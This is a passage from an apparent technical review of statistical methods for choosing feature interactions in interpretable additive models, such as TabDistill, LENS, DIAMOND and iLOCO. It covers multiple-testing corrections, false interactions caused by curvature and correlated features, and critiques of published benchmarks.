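On the appliance data, every model with interactions did worse than the one without, so adding the teacher's candidate pairs can make the student worse. More surprisingly, the teacher on the bicycle data predicted barely better than a sum of main effects, yet its candidate pairs cut the student's error by two thirds. The strongest pair was hour of the day and working day. A mediocre predictor can apparently still be good for choosing which features to pair.

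These results don't show that the teacher's pairs are better than those from FAST. An EBM, which uses FAST, had an error of 0.124 on the bicycle data and 0.265 on the California data, but it also builds its terms from trees instead of networks. To compare the selections, an analyst would have to fit the same kind of model with each list of pairs.

### Masking inputs

Another way to query a teacher is to mask some of a case's features, for example by replacing them with reference values. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible masks. An interaction index condenses the resulting predictions into one number for each set of features.

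*SPEX* (2025) avoids trying every mask by assuming that a few patterns account for most of the variation. Let m_i be 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if it is masked. Any function of the masks can be written as

$$f(m) = \sum_S F(S)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} m_i}$$

where S runs over all sets of features. SPEX estimates the few large coefficients F(S) from a sample of masks. Small errors in the predictions cause only small errors in these coefficients, which is not true of some other ways of writing the function.

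The coefficients are hard to interpret directly, but it is easy to convert them into an index. The Faith-Banzhaf index for a set T, with interactions of up to ℓ features, is

$$(-2)^{|T|} \sum_{S \supseteq T,\; |S| \le \ell} F(S)$$

according to the conversion table in *ProxySPEX* (2025). The formula follows from replacing each (−1)^m with 1 − 2m and collecting the terms in which exactly the features in T appear. The index is the amount that the prediction gains when all the features in T are present together, beyond what smaller sets contribute, in the best approximation that uses at most ℓ features at a time.

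For a big house in a good location, with a small house in a bad location as the reference, F(S) for the pair is (400 − 250 − 200 + 150)/4 = 25. The index is 4 × 25 = 100, the same extra 100 thousand as before. For a small house in a bad location, masking changes nothing and the index is zero. Each index therefore describes one case, and the analyst needs a way to combine indices across cases.

### TabDistill

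*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines these tools in a method called TabDistill. The teacher is TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many synthetic tables. For a new dataset, TabPFN takes the labelled cases as part of its input and predicts the unlabelled ones from them, without adjusting its weights.

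TabDistill has four steps:

1. Give the dataset to TabPFN.
2. Run SPEX on each case, with a budget of 500 samples, and use the Faith-Banzhaf index to find interactions of up to three features.
3. Count how many cases each interaction appears in.
4. Pass the most frequent interactions to an EBM, which learns their shapes from the data.

The count in step 3 ignores the size of the effect. An interaction that matters greatly for a small group, such as age and cancer among pneumonia patients, could rank below a weak one that appears almost everywhere.

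Jia and colleagues tested the method on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features. They gave the EBM between one and eight interactions from each of nine selection methods and ranked the methods by the accuracy of the resulting models. The table shows each method's mean rank over all datasets and numbers of interactions, where lower is better. F1 is a classification score that penalizes both missed positives and false alarms.

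| Method | Mean absolute error (regression) | F1 (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| TabDistill | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| FAST | 4.64 | 3.81 |
| RuleFit | 5.16 | 4.31 |

These ranks may exaggerate TabDistill's advantage, because the other six methods were versions of TabDistill with different indices. Nine ranks without ties average 5, but in the regression tests with one interaction they average only about 2.5, so the methods must have tied often, with tied methods sharing the better rank. Suppose all seven versions of TabDistill choose one term, FAST chooses another, and each choice wins on half the datasets. Without RuleFit, FAST would rank first or eighth and average 4.5, while TabDistill would rank first or second and average 1.5, although neither selection is better. The actual averages for one interaction were 3.56 for FAST and 1.82 for TabDistill, so they are weak evidence for TabDistill.

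With eight interactions there were fewer ties, and the regression averages were 4.91 for FAST and 4.23 for TabDistill. FAST was slightly ahead on AUC with both five and six interactions. The RuleFit baseline ranked rules by the share of cases that satisfy them, which barely reflects how strong an interaction is, so its poor result is weak evidence against taking candidates from trees.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. In a case study of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, each method supplied ten interactions for predicting the price. The mean absolute error on the test data was 536 with TabDistill, 540 with FAST and 546 with RuleFit. Unlike FAST, TabDistill could choose triples as well as pairs, so part of any improvement may come from the larger candidate set. Comparing FAST with a version of TabDistill restricted to pairs would separate this effect from that of the selection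 method.

One of the selected triples is longitude, latitude and model type. To support this choice, Jia and colleagues report that the median price of non-sport cars is highest in the north-east, while sport models are cheapest there. But these medians are not adjusted for age or mileage, which could also differ between regions.

In another experiment, they varied the number of samples available for selecting interactions and compared the eight interactions each method selected with those it selected from 500 samples. The table shows the share that matched.

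| Method | 100 samples | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDistill | 60% | 82% | 88% | 75% |
| FAST | 58% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| RuleFit | 38% | 50% | 54% | 51% |

TabDistill was clearly more consistent with 200 or more samples. Chance alone would produce some overlap, especially for FAST. With nine features, two random selections of eight pairs would overlap by 22% on average, compared with 7% if the eight could also include triples. For TabDistill, the samples appear to be masked queries to the teacher. FAST makes no such queries and must be using fewer cases, so the two rows may not measure the same kind of stability.

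Neither experiment shows that the selected interactions are real. A term can improve predictions because it stands in for a correlated feature, and a method can select the same false pair every time. Jia and colleagues ran simulations with known interactions, but used them to compare how accurately TabPFN and other models predicted the outcome, not to check how many of TabDistill's selections were correct.

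The benchmark was also restricted to small datasets. The version of TabPFN used can handle up to 10,000 cases and 500 features, but the number of queries limits the dataset size. At 500 queries per case, a dataset with 1,500 cases requires 750,000 predictions. Since nine features have only 512 possible masks, the benchmark hardly tested whether SPEX can find interactions among many features from a small fraction of the masks.

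ProxySPEX reduces the computation by fitting a tree model to the masked predictions and taking the coefficients from that model. It keeps just enough coefficients to account for 95% of their total squared size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) finds that even a 99.9% cutoff removed more than 48% of the coefficients on one dataset. It proposes ProxySHAP, which instead computes the index directly from the trees. Both methods add a second approximation between the data and the list of candidates.

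### Counting an interaction twice

Some student models take more from the teacher than a list of candidate interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents the conditionally additive local model, or CALM, which shows an interaction as several curves instead of a heat map. For bicycle rentals, it has one curve for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off.

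The training procedure uses a teacher, boosted trees by default, to find these conditions. For each feature, it measures how much the feature's effect varies from case to case, then splits the cases by other features to reduce that variation. When hour and working day interact, the effects of both vary, so the procedure proposes two descriptions of the same interaction, an hour curve for each type of day and a working-day effect for each part of the day. The CALM paper warns that keeping both counts the interaction twice and can make the copy less faithful to the teacher than keeping one.

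The house prices show how this happens. Suppose the copy has a separate size effect for each location and a single average effect for location. In a good location, being big adds 100 thousand to the price and being small subtracts 100 thousand. In a bad location, the size effect is plus or minus 50 thousand. A good location itself adds 50 thousand, and a bad one subtracts 50 thousand. Adding these effects to the average price of 250 thousand reproduces the teacher exactly. Now suppose the copy also makes the location effect depend on size, so that it is plus or minus 75 thousand for big houses and 25 thousand for small ones.

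| House | Teacher | One description | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, big | 400 | 400 | 425 |
| good, small | 200 | 200 | 175 |
| bad, big | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| bad, small | 150 | 150 | 175 |

With both descriptions, every price is off by 25 thousand, the same as if the copy had no interaction. Adjusting the average level for each location and each size does not help, because the errors already average zero within each of these groups.

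CALM therefore starts with one curve per feature and repeatedly adds the set of conditions that brings the copy closest to the teacher. It stops when the next set would explain less than one more percentage point of the variance in the teacher's predictions, and only afterwards fits the final curves to the real outcome. On 24 datasets, CALMs added about eight curves on average to a model without interactions, while EBMs used about 15 pair surfaces. The EBMs were more accurate on 11 datasets and the CALMs on one, and they tied on the other 12.

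An additive model that refits all its terms to the outcome can correct the doubled effect, but the reader still has to look at redundant graphs. In the car-price study, TabDistill's ten interactions included vehicle model, age and mileage as a triple, plus all three pairs of those features. An unrestricted function of all three features could represent everything in the pairs.

### What the teacher gets wrong

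A teacher can supply only the interactions it has learned. If boosted trees have missed a pure interaction because no first split looked useful, H will be close to zero and the student will not include the pair. The CALM paper acknowledges this limit and adds that the student has no interactions if its teacher is nearly additive.

A teacher can also learn interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. Friedman and Popescu warn that this can happen even in a highly accurate model when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the price of a house depends on the square of its living area, and the number of rooms is almost proportional to the area. Area times rooms then predicts the price nearly as well as area squared, and a flexible model may use either. If it uses the product, H and the masking indices will correctly detect an interaction in the teacher, even though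 the price depends on area alone. Friedman and Popescu modify how RuleFit grows its trees to discourage such interactions. Jia and colleagues concede that TabDistill can pass on spurious or unstable interactions from TabPFN.

Refitting the terms to the original data does not remove this error, because the product of area and rooms would still improve a student whose curve for area is too stiff. A better test is to give the student flexible main effects first, then check whether the candidate pair still improves predictions on cases that neither model has seen. This would show that the product is unnecessary. It would also catch interactions that the teacher learned from noise, which could appear to help if the student were tested on the teacher's training cases. Finding the same pair with a second teacher of a different kind is further evidence, but the same correlation may have caused the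 same error in both.

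## Deciding how many terms to keep

An analyst who ranks feature pairs needs a rule for where to cut the list, because some pair will come out on top even if no features interact. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs. If none of them interact, about 61 pairs will still pass a test at the 5% level. With 500 cases, the product of two features that correlates most strongly with the residuals will typically reach a correlation of about 0.15 by chance.

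### Why ordinary p-values fail after a search

A term's p-value is the probability that a term with no effect would look at least as strong. The usual calculation assumes that the analyst picked the term before looking at the data. Among 1,225 pairs with no effect, the strongest typically has a p-value of about 0.0006. This would be strong evidence for a pair chosen in advance, but it is normal for the strongest pair in a search of that size.

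The search also exaggerates effects. Suppose one real pair has a true correlation of 0.10 with the residuals. To rank above the best of the useless pairs, it usually needs a sample correlation above 0.15. When it ranks first, its estimated effect is therefore usually at least 50% too large.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of candidates. A pair then needs a p-value below 0.00004, which with 500 cases requires a correlation of about 0.18. A pair with a true correlation of 0.15 would pass less than a quarter of the time.

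Other corrections limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false pairs among those kept. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does this for any dependence between the tests, which matters because tests of pairs that share a feature are usually dependent. Allowing for any dependence makes the procedure stricter. With 1,225 pairs, it is stricter than Bonferroni's correction unless at least eight pairs pass.

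A correction for multiple testing has to count every pair that was screened. If an analyst screens 1,225 pairs, tests the top ten on the same data and corrects for only ten tests, the p-values are still far too small. Correcting for ten is enough only if the final test uses new cases. With 250 cases for choosing the ten pairs and another 250 for testing them, a pair again needs a correlation of about 0.18 in the test, and it must also rank in the top ten on the first 250.

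### A fixed number of pairs

A fixed count is the easiest cutoff to apply. InterpretML's default has changed a lot and is now three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. According to InterpretML's *Recent Releases of interpret*, the default was no pairs before January 2021 and ten from then on. By early 2025, it was apparently 0.9 pairs per feature, the value in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. The June 2025 release notes mention an increase without giving a number, and the March 2026 notes (InterpretML, 2026) list no further change. For a regression with 50 features, these defaults give 0, 10, 45 and 250 pairs in turn.

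The number of pairs can also depend on the programming language. CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, the manual for an R version of the software, still gives a default of 0.9. The same data could therefore produce a model with 45 pairs in R and 250 in Python.

When a dataset has few features, the current defaults allow every pair, so no selection takes place. Eleven features form 55 pairs, exactly five per feature, so a default regression model with up to 11 features can include all of them. A default classification model can include every pair with up to seven features.

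InterpretML recommends choosing the number of pairs mainly for readability. For regression, it gives an average of 25 to 50 pairs per feature as the most accurate setting, which is usually too many to interpret. At 25 per feature, a model with 51 or fewer features would include every possible pair. InterpretML suggests starting with more pairs than the reader wants and then dropping the less important ones. But by default the software measures a term's importance by the average size of its contribution, so a false pair that contributes a lot can be kept.

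A fixed count is no evidence that so many interactions exist, because the procedure would return just as many pairs from pure noise.

### The number that predicts best

Many analysts try several numbers of interaction terms and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, tested this rule with FAST on simulated data with 20,000 cases, 50 features and three true pairs. They tried eight counts between 0 and 20. The largest, 20, had the lowest error in every run, so 85% of the selected pairs were false.

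In 83% of the false pairs, one of the two features had a main effect, and the pair surface lowered held-out error by fitting curvature that the main-effect term had missed. In further simulations with no interactions, the rule kept at least one pair in 30% of runs, and in 60% of runs when some features were correlated.

Using held-out error to decide when to stop adding interactions does prevent an analyst from adding far too many. On 10,459 credit applications with 23 features, adding all 253 pairs to an additive model raised the log loss on test data from 0.551 to 0.592, and an analyst following this rule would have stopped much earlier. The rule is sensible if the model only has to predict, but it is a poor way to decide how many interactions to list.

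### Repeating the selection on resamples

An analyst can also draw many random samples from the data, repeat the whole selection on each, and keep the pairs selected in most of them. If no pair really interacts and each run picks ten of 1,225 pairs, a given pair would be selected in fewer than 1% of truly independent samples.

Resamples of one dataset are not independent, however. Two samples that each contain 80% of the cases share at least 60% of the dataset. A chance pattern in the full data will survive in most resamples, so the same false pair can be selected repeatedly. Frequent selection shows that a pair doesn't depend on a handful of cases, but it is weaker evidence of a real interaction than finding the pair again in cases that weren't used to discover it.

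### Replication on separate cases

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, looks for the same interaction in two models trained on different cases. It works with any learning algorithm and needs only the models' predictions.

1. Split the cases into three equal parts. Train one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second.
2. For each pair, tabulate the first model's partial dependence, its average prediction with the two features fixed, over a grid of their values. From every cell of this table, subtract the row mean and the column mean and add the overall mean. The result, r₁, contains only the interaction.
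3. Build the same kind of table, r₂, from the second model, taking the other features from the third part of the data.
4. Measure how much of the first pattern the second model reproduces.

The last step uses the replication ratio,

$$\theta = \frac{\text{average of } r_1 r_2}{\text{average of } r_1^2}$$

where both averages run over the cells of the table. Suppose the first model has learned the house prices with the interaction exactly. Its four cells are then +25, −25, −25 and +25 thousand. If the second model has +20, −20, −20 and +20, the ratio is 0.8. The strength of the first pattern is the square root of the average of r₁², or 25, so the second model reproduces a strength of 0.8 × 25 = 20.

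Noise in a single model always gives r₁² a positive average. Two models trained on separate cases have independent noise, so the products of their noise tend to cancel out.

A high ratio is not enough to justify keeping an interaction, because both models can make the same systematic error. Suppose house prices are additive in size and location, but the algorithm grows a small tree that splits on size only within good locations. The tree then shows an interaction, and a second tree of the same kind will show it too. Such a shared interaction can be extremely weak and still have a ratio near 1.

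LENS therefore also requires the reproduced strength to be significantly above a floor. The floor is the largest of a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions. LENS computes a p-value for each pair from the third part of the data and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to all pairs at 5%, which can leave the list empty.

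The method trains only two models, however many features there are. It took about four minutes on one graphics processor for 1,225 pairs. Some other tests compute p-values by comparing the original score with scores from many refitted models. After B refits, such a p-value cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1). Keeping three of 1,225 pairs under the same correction would therefore take about 63,000 refits, or roughly five days.

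### Two pairs in French car insurance

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits, the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, and LENS kept that pair. The second model reproduced only 3% of the pattern for the fifth-ranked pair, vehicle age and region, and LENS rejected it.

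Most of the brand pattern comes from new cars of a single brand. For these cars, the first model predicts a claim rate 2.3 times as high as the table's main effects imply. The raw records also show a high rate for them, 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand and at most 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

The region pattern also concerns new cars, but each model had only a few hundred to a few thousand of them per region. The two models learned regional corrections of about the same size, but the corrections mostly differed in which regions were high or low. Over the five splits, this feature pair ranked between fourth and fifth on average. A top-five cutoff would therefore usually have kept it, but LENS never did.

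LENS kept 12 pairs on average, which gave 90% of the improvement in prediction that all 36 pairs brought to an additive model. The same number of pairs, chosen as the strongest in the first model, gave about 71%. Predictions were still slightly better with all 36 pairs than with LENS's 12, so choosing by held-out error alone would have meant keeping them all.

The lists were much less consistent on the credit applications and a second credit dataset. LENS kept about two pairs on one dataset and five on the other, with little overlap between splits. The additive models already predicted about as well as boosted trees on both datasets, so any interactions were weak. In such data, passing the test in one split is only modest evidence that a pair interacts.

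### How the H statistic reverses rankings

LENS ranks pairs by the size of their interaction, whereas Friedman and Popescu's H statistic divides that size by the variation in the pair's whole joint effect. The H statistic can therefore rank a negligible interaction above a strong one.

Gao and Sun give the example of four independent features, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a fitted model

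$$f = 10x_1 + x_1x_2 + \varepsilon\, x_3x_4$$

where ε is a tiny error. For x₁ and x₂, the interaction has an average square of 1 and the main effect one of 100, so H² is 1/101. For x₃ and x₄, there is no main effect, so H² is 1 however small ε becomes. H² therefore ranks the false pair first, while the size of the interaction ranks the true pair first whenever ε is below 1.

Let M be the average square of a pair's main effects and Δ the average square of its interaction. Ranking by H² reverses the order that Δ gives two pairs exactly when the pair with the larger Δ also has the larger ratio M/Δ. This is common because features that interact often have strong main effects too. On boosted trees fitted to 12 known functions, the top 15 pairs by H² contained 48% of the true pairs on average, compared with 88% when the same fitted models' pairs were ranked by Δ.

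H² therefore shouldn't decide which pairs enter a model.

### Artificial features as controls

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, a method that sets its cutoff using artificial features called knockoffs. A knockoff imitates a real feature's correlations with the other features, but adds no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. DIAMOND trains one model on the real features and their knockoffs, then scores all the pairs. It uses the number of high-scoring pairs that contain a knockoff to estimate how many pairs of real features score well by chance. The user sets the acceptable false discovery rate, which was 20% in the published simulations.

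The method needs no p-values, but the knockoffs are proper controls only if the analyst can model how all the features vary together. The scores must also be comparable for real and artificial pairs. Chen and colleagues found that existing importance scores are not, because they mix main effects into the interaction. DIAMOND is therefore meant to remove the main effects from the scores before comparing them.

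In simulations with 20,000 cases and 30 features, DIAMOND met its 20% target for the false discovery rate with several kinds of model. It also met the target when each knockoff was just a shuffled copy of the feature, although it then found fewer true pairs. The result with shuffled copies is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the simulated features were apparently independent, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature is already close to a valid knockoff.

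### Leaving features out

Another approach is to retrain the model without some of its features and measure how much the error grows. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, define the score of a pair as

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}$$

where Δ_j is the increase in error without feature j, and Δ_jk the increase without both features.

In the house-price example with the interaction, with prices in thousands, leaving out size raises the mean squared error by 6,250, leaving out location raises it by 3,125, and leaving out both raises it by 8,750. The score is 6,250 + 3,125 − 8,750 = 625. This is the average square of the interaction, 25², because the first two increases each include it and the third includes it only once.

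This calculation is unreliable when features are correlated. If two important features carry almost the same information, removing either one barely hurts the model's performance, but removing both hurts it greatly, so the score is strongly negative. Little and colleagues treat this as a useful way to find important correlated features, but the negative score could also hide a real interaction between them.

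Two methods give confidence intervals for a pair's score. The first trains the models on one part of the data and computes the score for each case in the other part. It assumes that the cases are independent and that there are not too many extreme scores, but it assumes nothing about how the features are distributed. With 50 features, scoring every pair requires training 1,276 models. The second method trains many small models on random subsets of cases and features, called minipatches, and averages the predictions of the models that left out the relevant features. It needs no further training for each pair, but it requires a great many sufficiently small minipatches, and predictions that don't differ too much from one minipatch to another.

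The interval from the first method describes the particular models the analyst trained. For a pair of irrelevant features, the errors of four separately trained models will rarely cancel exactly, so with enough test cases the interval can exclude zero even though the features do not interact.

### How many false pairs each method keeps

Gao and Sun ran all these methods on simulated data with 50 features and 20,000 cases. The table shows results for LENS and DIAMOND with boosted trees, averaged over 20 runs with independent features.

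| Method | Runs that keep any pair when none is real | Pairs kept when three are real | Share of those pairs that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 3 | 1% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 4 | 18% |
| FAST with held-out error | 30% | 20 | 85% |
| H² with 100 refits | 100% | 74 | 96% |
| iLOCO with data splitting | 45% | 399 | 98% |
| iLOCO with minipatches | 100% | 488 | 99% |

DIAMOND found 93% of the three true pairs on average, and the other methods found them all. When no interaction exists, any non-empty list is entirely false, so the first column is also the false discovery rate. DIAMOND's rate of 90% is far above its 20% target. In nearly all of its false pairs, both features had main effects. The fitted model had attributed a small part of these effects to the pair, and knockoffs cannot reveal this because they have no main effects.

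When the data had no interactions, LENS kept one pair in 7 of 120 boosted-tree runs, which used 10 to 50 features, and none in the others. With a neural network, it kept none when the features were independent, and one pair in 9 of 60 runs when some were correlated.

On the ten functions from DIAMOND's own simulations, LENS found 91% of the material interactions, meaning those that move the function by at least 2% of its standard deviation, and DIAMOND found 45%. This definition favours LENS, which uses the same 2% in its floor. But LENS still found twice as many when every pair labelled as true was counted (62% against 31%). LENS kept no false pairs on these functions, while 7% of the pairs DIAMOND kept were false.

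These results are strong, but they depend on the 2% floor. Gao and Sun chose this value in pilot runs because it was the lowest that gave almost no false pairs in simulations without interactions and recovered the three true pairs almost every time. At a 1% floor, LENS with boosted trees kept a false pair in a third of the runs without interactions. At 5%, it found only 64% of the material interactions. By contrast, changing the level of the statistical test from 1% to 20% changed none of the simulated lists.

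With LENS, the user chooses how large an effect must be to matter instead of how many pairs to keep. This is an improvement because an expert can often judge what size of effect matters. For example, an insurer might include an interaction only if it changes the claim rate by at least 1%.

### A false pair that replicates

A surrogate pair, which scores well because its features correlate with those of a true pair, can pass every step of LENS. Gao and Sun count an interaction as real if the same algorithm, trained on new cases, learns it again at a meaningful strength. A surrogate pair meets that definition if the algorithm assigns it part of a true interaction in every sample.

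One simulation had a single true pair and a noisy copy of each of its features, correlated at 0.9 with the original. With boosted trees, LENS kept the true pair and two surrogate pairs that included a copy in 19 of 20 runs, so two of the three pairs it kept were false. With a neural network, it kept only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The surrogates in the boosted trees were about a seventh as strong as the true pair. A higher minimum strength would remove them, but it would also remove any true interaction that is equally weak.

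Using a different algorithm for the second model might help, as Gao and Sun suggest, but they haven't tested it. For now, a pair that passes LENS is very unlikely to be a quirk of one sample, but passing doesn't show that it is the right pair.

### Testing a pair with the others in the model

Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes*, test one pair while keeping all the main effects and other pairs in the model. If the true pair is among those others, a surrogate pair should have little left to explain, though strong correlation will still make the two hard to tell apart.

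A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how similar the function's values should be for two cases with similar features. The model is a sum of such functions, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. If the variance of a pair's function is zero, that function drops out of the model, so testing for the interaction means testing whether the variance is zero.

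The test fits the model without the pair's interaction term and examines the residuals. If cases with similar values of both features have more similar residuals than this model implies, the pair probably interacts. The interaction can have any smooth shape.

The model assumes normally distributed errors with the same variance for every case, and no interactions among three or more features. These assumptions are stronger than those of LENS or iLOCO. In return, the test uses all the data at once, which makes it attractive for small studies. Wiecha and colleagues applied it to 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina and found that obesity was associated with arsenic in private wells, and that this association may depend on income.

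They recommend then fitting the selected terms as smooth curves and surfaces. An analyst who tests every pair this way still has to correct for the number of tests, and p-values from the refitted model would not account for the selection. For EBMs, *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides confidence intervals for each single-feature curve, but these do not determine which pairs to include in the model.

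### When new data change the list

Insurers retrain their pricing models regularly, and each retraining can select different pairs. Côté and Côté (2026) studied this in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, using three public car-insurance datasets. Because the datasets had no dates, they simulated an update by training a first model on a random subset of about 70% of the training cases, then retraining from scratch on all of them.

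To measure the change, they compared each term's graph before and after the update. They averaged the squared difference over the test cases, added up the results for all terms and took the square root. A pair missing from one of the models counts as zero in that model.

An EBM for claim frequency was retuned and retrained with more cases from a dataset of 163,212 policyholders. Most of the pairs that contributed heavily to the resulting change were present in only one of the two models. Because the data were split at random, this came from adding cases and retuning, not from a shift in the market or in driving behaviour. Some main effects also changed considerably, mostly where there were few cases.

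Côté and Côté then tried several ways to make the updates smoother. The table shows their results for the same EBM, with prediction error measured by Poisson deviance.

| Retraining method | Change in the graphs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.108 | 0.5346 |
| Same pairs | 0.123 | 0.5348 |
| Same settings | 0.072 | 0.5352 |
| Same pairs and settings | 0.060 | 0.5351 |
| Starting from the old model's predictions | 0.052 | 0.5352 |

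Keeping the same pairs did not help on its own, probably because retuning allowed much finer steps in the main effects. When the settings were also fixed, keeping the pairs reduced the change by a further 17%. The effect varied between datasets. Keeping the pairs alone reduced the change by a third in one model of claim costs but made almost no difference in several others.

The loss of accuracy was tiny, so an insurer has good reason to keep the list of pairs and the settings fixed between major revisions. This makes successive graphs easier to compare, but it also retains any false pairs included in the first selection.

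## Telling false interactions from real ones

Some false interactions arise by chance, and testing on new cases removes most of them. Others recur in every sample because the model has the wrong curves, the wrong features or the wrong scale for the outcome, and more data only makes them look more certain.

### Curvature that looks like an interaction

Suppose two standard normal features, x₁ and x₂, have correlation 0.5, and the outcome is exactly x₁², so x₂ has no effect on it. An analyst who expects linear effects fits a regression with x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂.

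Neither the outcome nor the product correlates with x₁ or x₂, because positive and negative values cancel. The product's coefficient therefore depends on only two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1^2,\, x_1x_2) = E[x_1^3x_2] - E[x_1^2]\,E[x_1x_2] = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1x_2) = E[x_1^2x_2^2] - E[x_1x_2]^2 = 1.5 - 0.25 = 1.25$$

The coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The product explains 1²/1.25 = 0.8 units of variance, and the outcome's total variance is 2, so a term that doesn't belong in the model explains 40% of the variance.

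This happens because x₂ equals 0.5x₁ + u, where u is independent of x₁. The product x₁x₂ therefore equals 0.5x₁² + x₁u, which contains the x₁² term that the analyst left out. If the analyst adds x₁² to the regression, that term gets a coefficient of 1 and the product's coefficient drops to zero.

For any correlation ρ, the false coefficient is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). It is positive if the curve bends upwards and the features are positively correlated. If the effect levels off instead, the coefficient is negative, and the features seem to substitute for each other.

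Uri Simonsohn uses the same example on the blog Data Colada and compares the error to omitting a variable. His paper *Interacting with curves* (2024) reports that the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations. He recommends smooth main effects, which did well in 300 simulated scenarios with curved effects and no interaction.

Simonsohn also criticises a popular alternative in political science, which splits the cases into low, medium and high values of x₂ and fits a separate regression in each group. Each regression still assumes straight lines, and in several of his scenarios the method found false interactions more than 70% of the time. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025), a reply from the method's defenders, argues that he never clearly defines the causal effect at issue, and that his criticism fails once that effect is clearly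 defined.

Whether the example contains an interaction depends on the definition. The slope of x₁² is 2x₁, and its average among cases with a given x₂ is exactly x₂. The average effect of x₁ is larger where x₂ is high, because those cases tend to lie on a steeper part of the curve. But changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed would not change the slope, so an additive model needs no term for the pair.

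### How flexible the main effects must be

*On the ambiguity of interaction and nonlinear main effects* (Matuschek and Kliegl, 2017) reanalysed a survey in which 7,748 children said how many years of education they expected to complete. Their mothers' and fathers' education had a correlation of 0.67. The table shows the coefficient for the product of the two. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call the coefficient significant if its t-value is above 2 or below −2.

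| Main effects | Coefficient of the product | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | +0.017 | 11.8 |
| Lines and squares | −0.012 | −3.8 |
| Smooth curves | −0.002 | −1.5 |

An earlier study stopped at the second row and concluded that adding squared terms revealed a hidden negative interaction. With smooth curves, there is no clear interaction.

Squared terms are enough to prevent false interactions only if the features are linearly related. Matuschek and Kliegl simulated an outcome of x₁³ plus noise, with x₂ equal to 4x₁² plus independent variation. These features are uncorrelated, but their product contains 4x₁³, so a false interaction can still appear. With x₁² in the model, the product had an average t-value of about 4.1, and smooth curves reduced it to 0.3.

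*Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) raises the same objection to sprinter, the reluctant method that fits linear and squared terms before it ranks products. Sprinter can still select interactions that a fully flexible additive fit would make unnecessary. EBMs fit flexible curves first, but they can have the same problem if that stage stops too early.

Flexible curves can also absorb part of a real interaction, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂ and the features are again standard normal with correlation 0.5. The best sum of two curves, 0.4x₁² + 0.4x₂² plus a constant, explains 64% of the variance, leaving only 36% for the pair. Matuschek and Kliegl conclude that statistics alone cannot resolve this ambiguity, and that researchers would need an experiment that makes the features independent.

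Many interactions survive the stricter test. Matuschek and Kliegl also reanalysed 13,523 eye fixations by readers of Uighur, a language whose words can carry several suffixes. Once the model allowed curved main effects, the apparent interaction between word length and suffix length vanished (its t-value fell from 3.1 to 0.4), but the interaction between word length and the distance the eye had just jumped kept most of its size (its t-value was −7.9).

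### Surrogate pairs

Correlated features cause another error even when every main effect has the right shape. Suppose x₁ and x₂ interact through their product, and x₃ is a noisy copy of x₂ with no effect of its own. If all three are standard normal and x₁ is independent of the others, the correlation between x₁x₃ and x₁x₂ equals the correlation between x₃ and x₂. If that correlation is 0.95, x₁x₃ explains 90% of the variance that x₁x₂ explains, and a ranking that scores pairs one at a time will rank the two close together.

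Fitting both pairs in one model can separate the surrogate from the true pair. But only about 10% of the surrogate's variance is independent of the true pair, so the analyst needs roughly ten times as many cases to estimate the surrogate's coefficient as precisely as if it were fitted alone.

Lou and colleagues argue that a GA2M can tolerate false pairs because the later fit filters them out. In their ten-feature test, they made x₆, which the test formula doesn't use, correlate with x₁ at 0.5 in one dataset and 0.95 in another. FAST chose 20 pairs, and boosting then built a surface for each. They tracked each pair's weight, the standard deviation of its contribution. FAST could wrongly select x₂ with x₆, because x₂ interacts with x₁ and x₆ correlates with x₁, but the weight of this false pair fell quickly as boosting proceeded.

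A simplified calculation shows how correlation can give a false interaction some of a real one's effect. Suppose a model contains a true term and a correlated copy of it, and many tiny steps adjust both coefficients together. The copy's coefficient rises at first, then falls back to zero as the true term's coefficient approaches 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between the terms, the copy's coefficient peaks at about 0.19. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaks at about 0.44 and then falls ten times more slowly. If boosting stops before it has fallen close to zero, the false pair keeps part of the effect.

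The experiment shows only that filtering can work under easy conditions. It used one formula without noise and reported on one false pair, whose true counterpart was among the strongest interactions. FAST shortlisted 20 of only 45 possible pairs, so the true pair was almost certainly among them. If a false pair takes the true pair's place on the shortlist, the later fit cannot recover the true pair.

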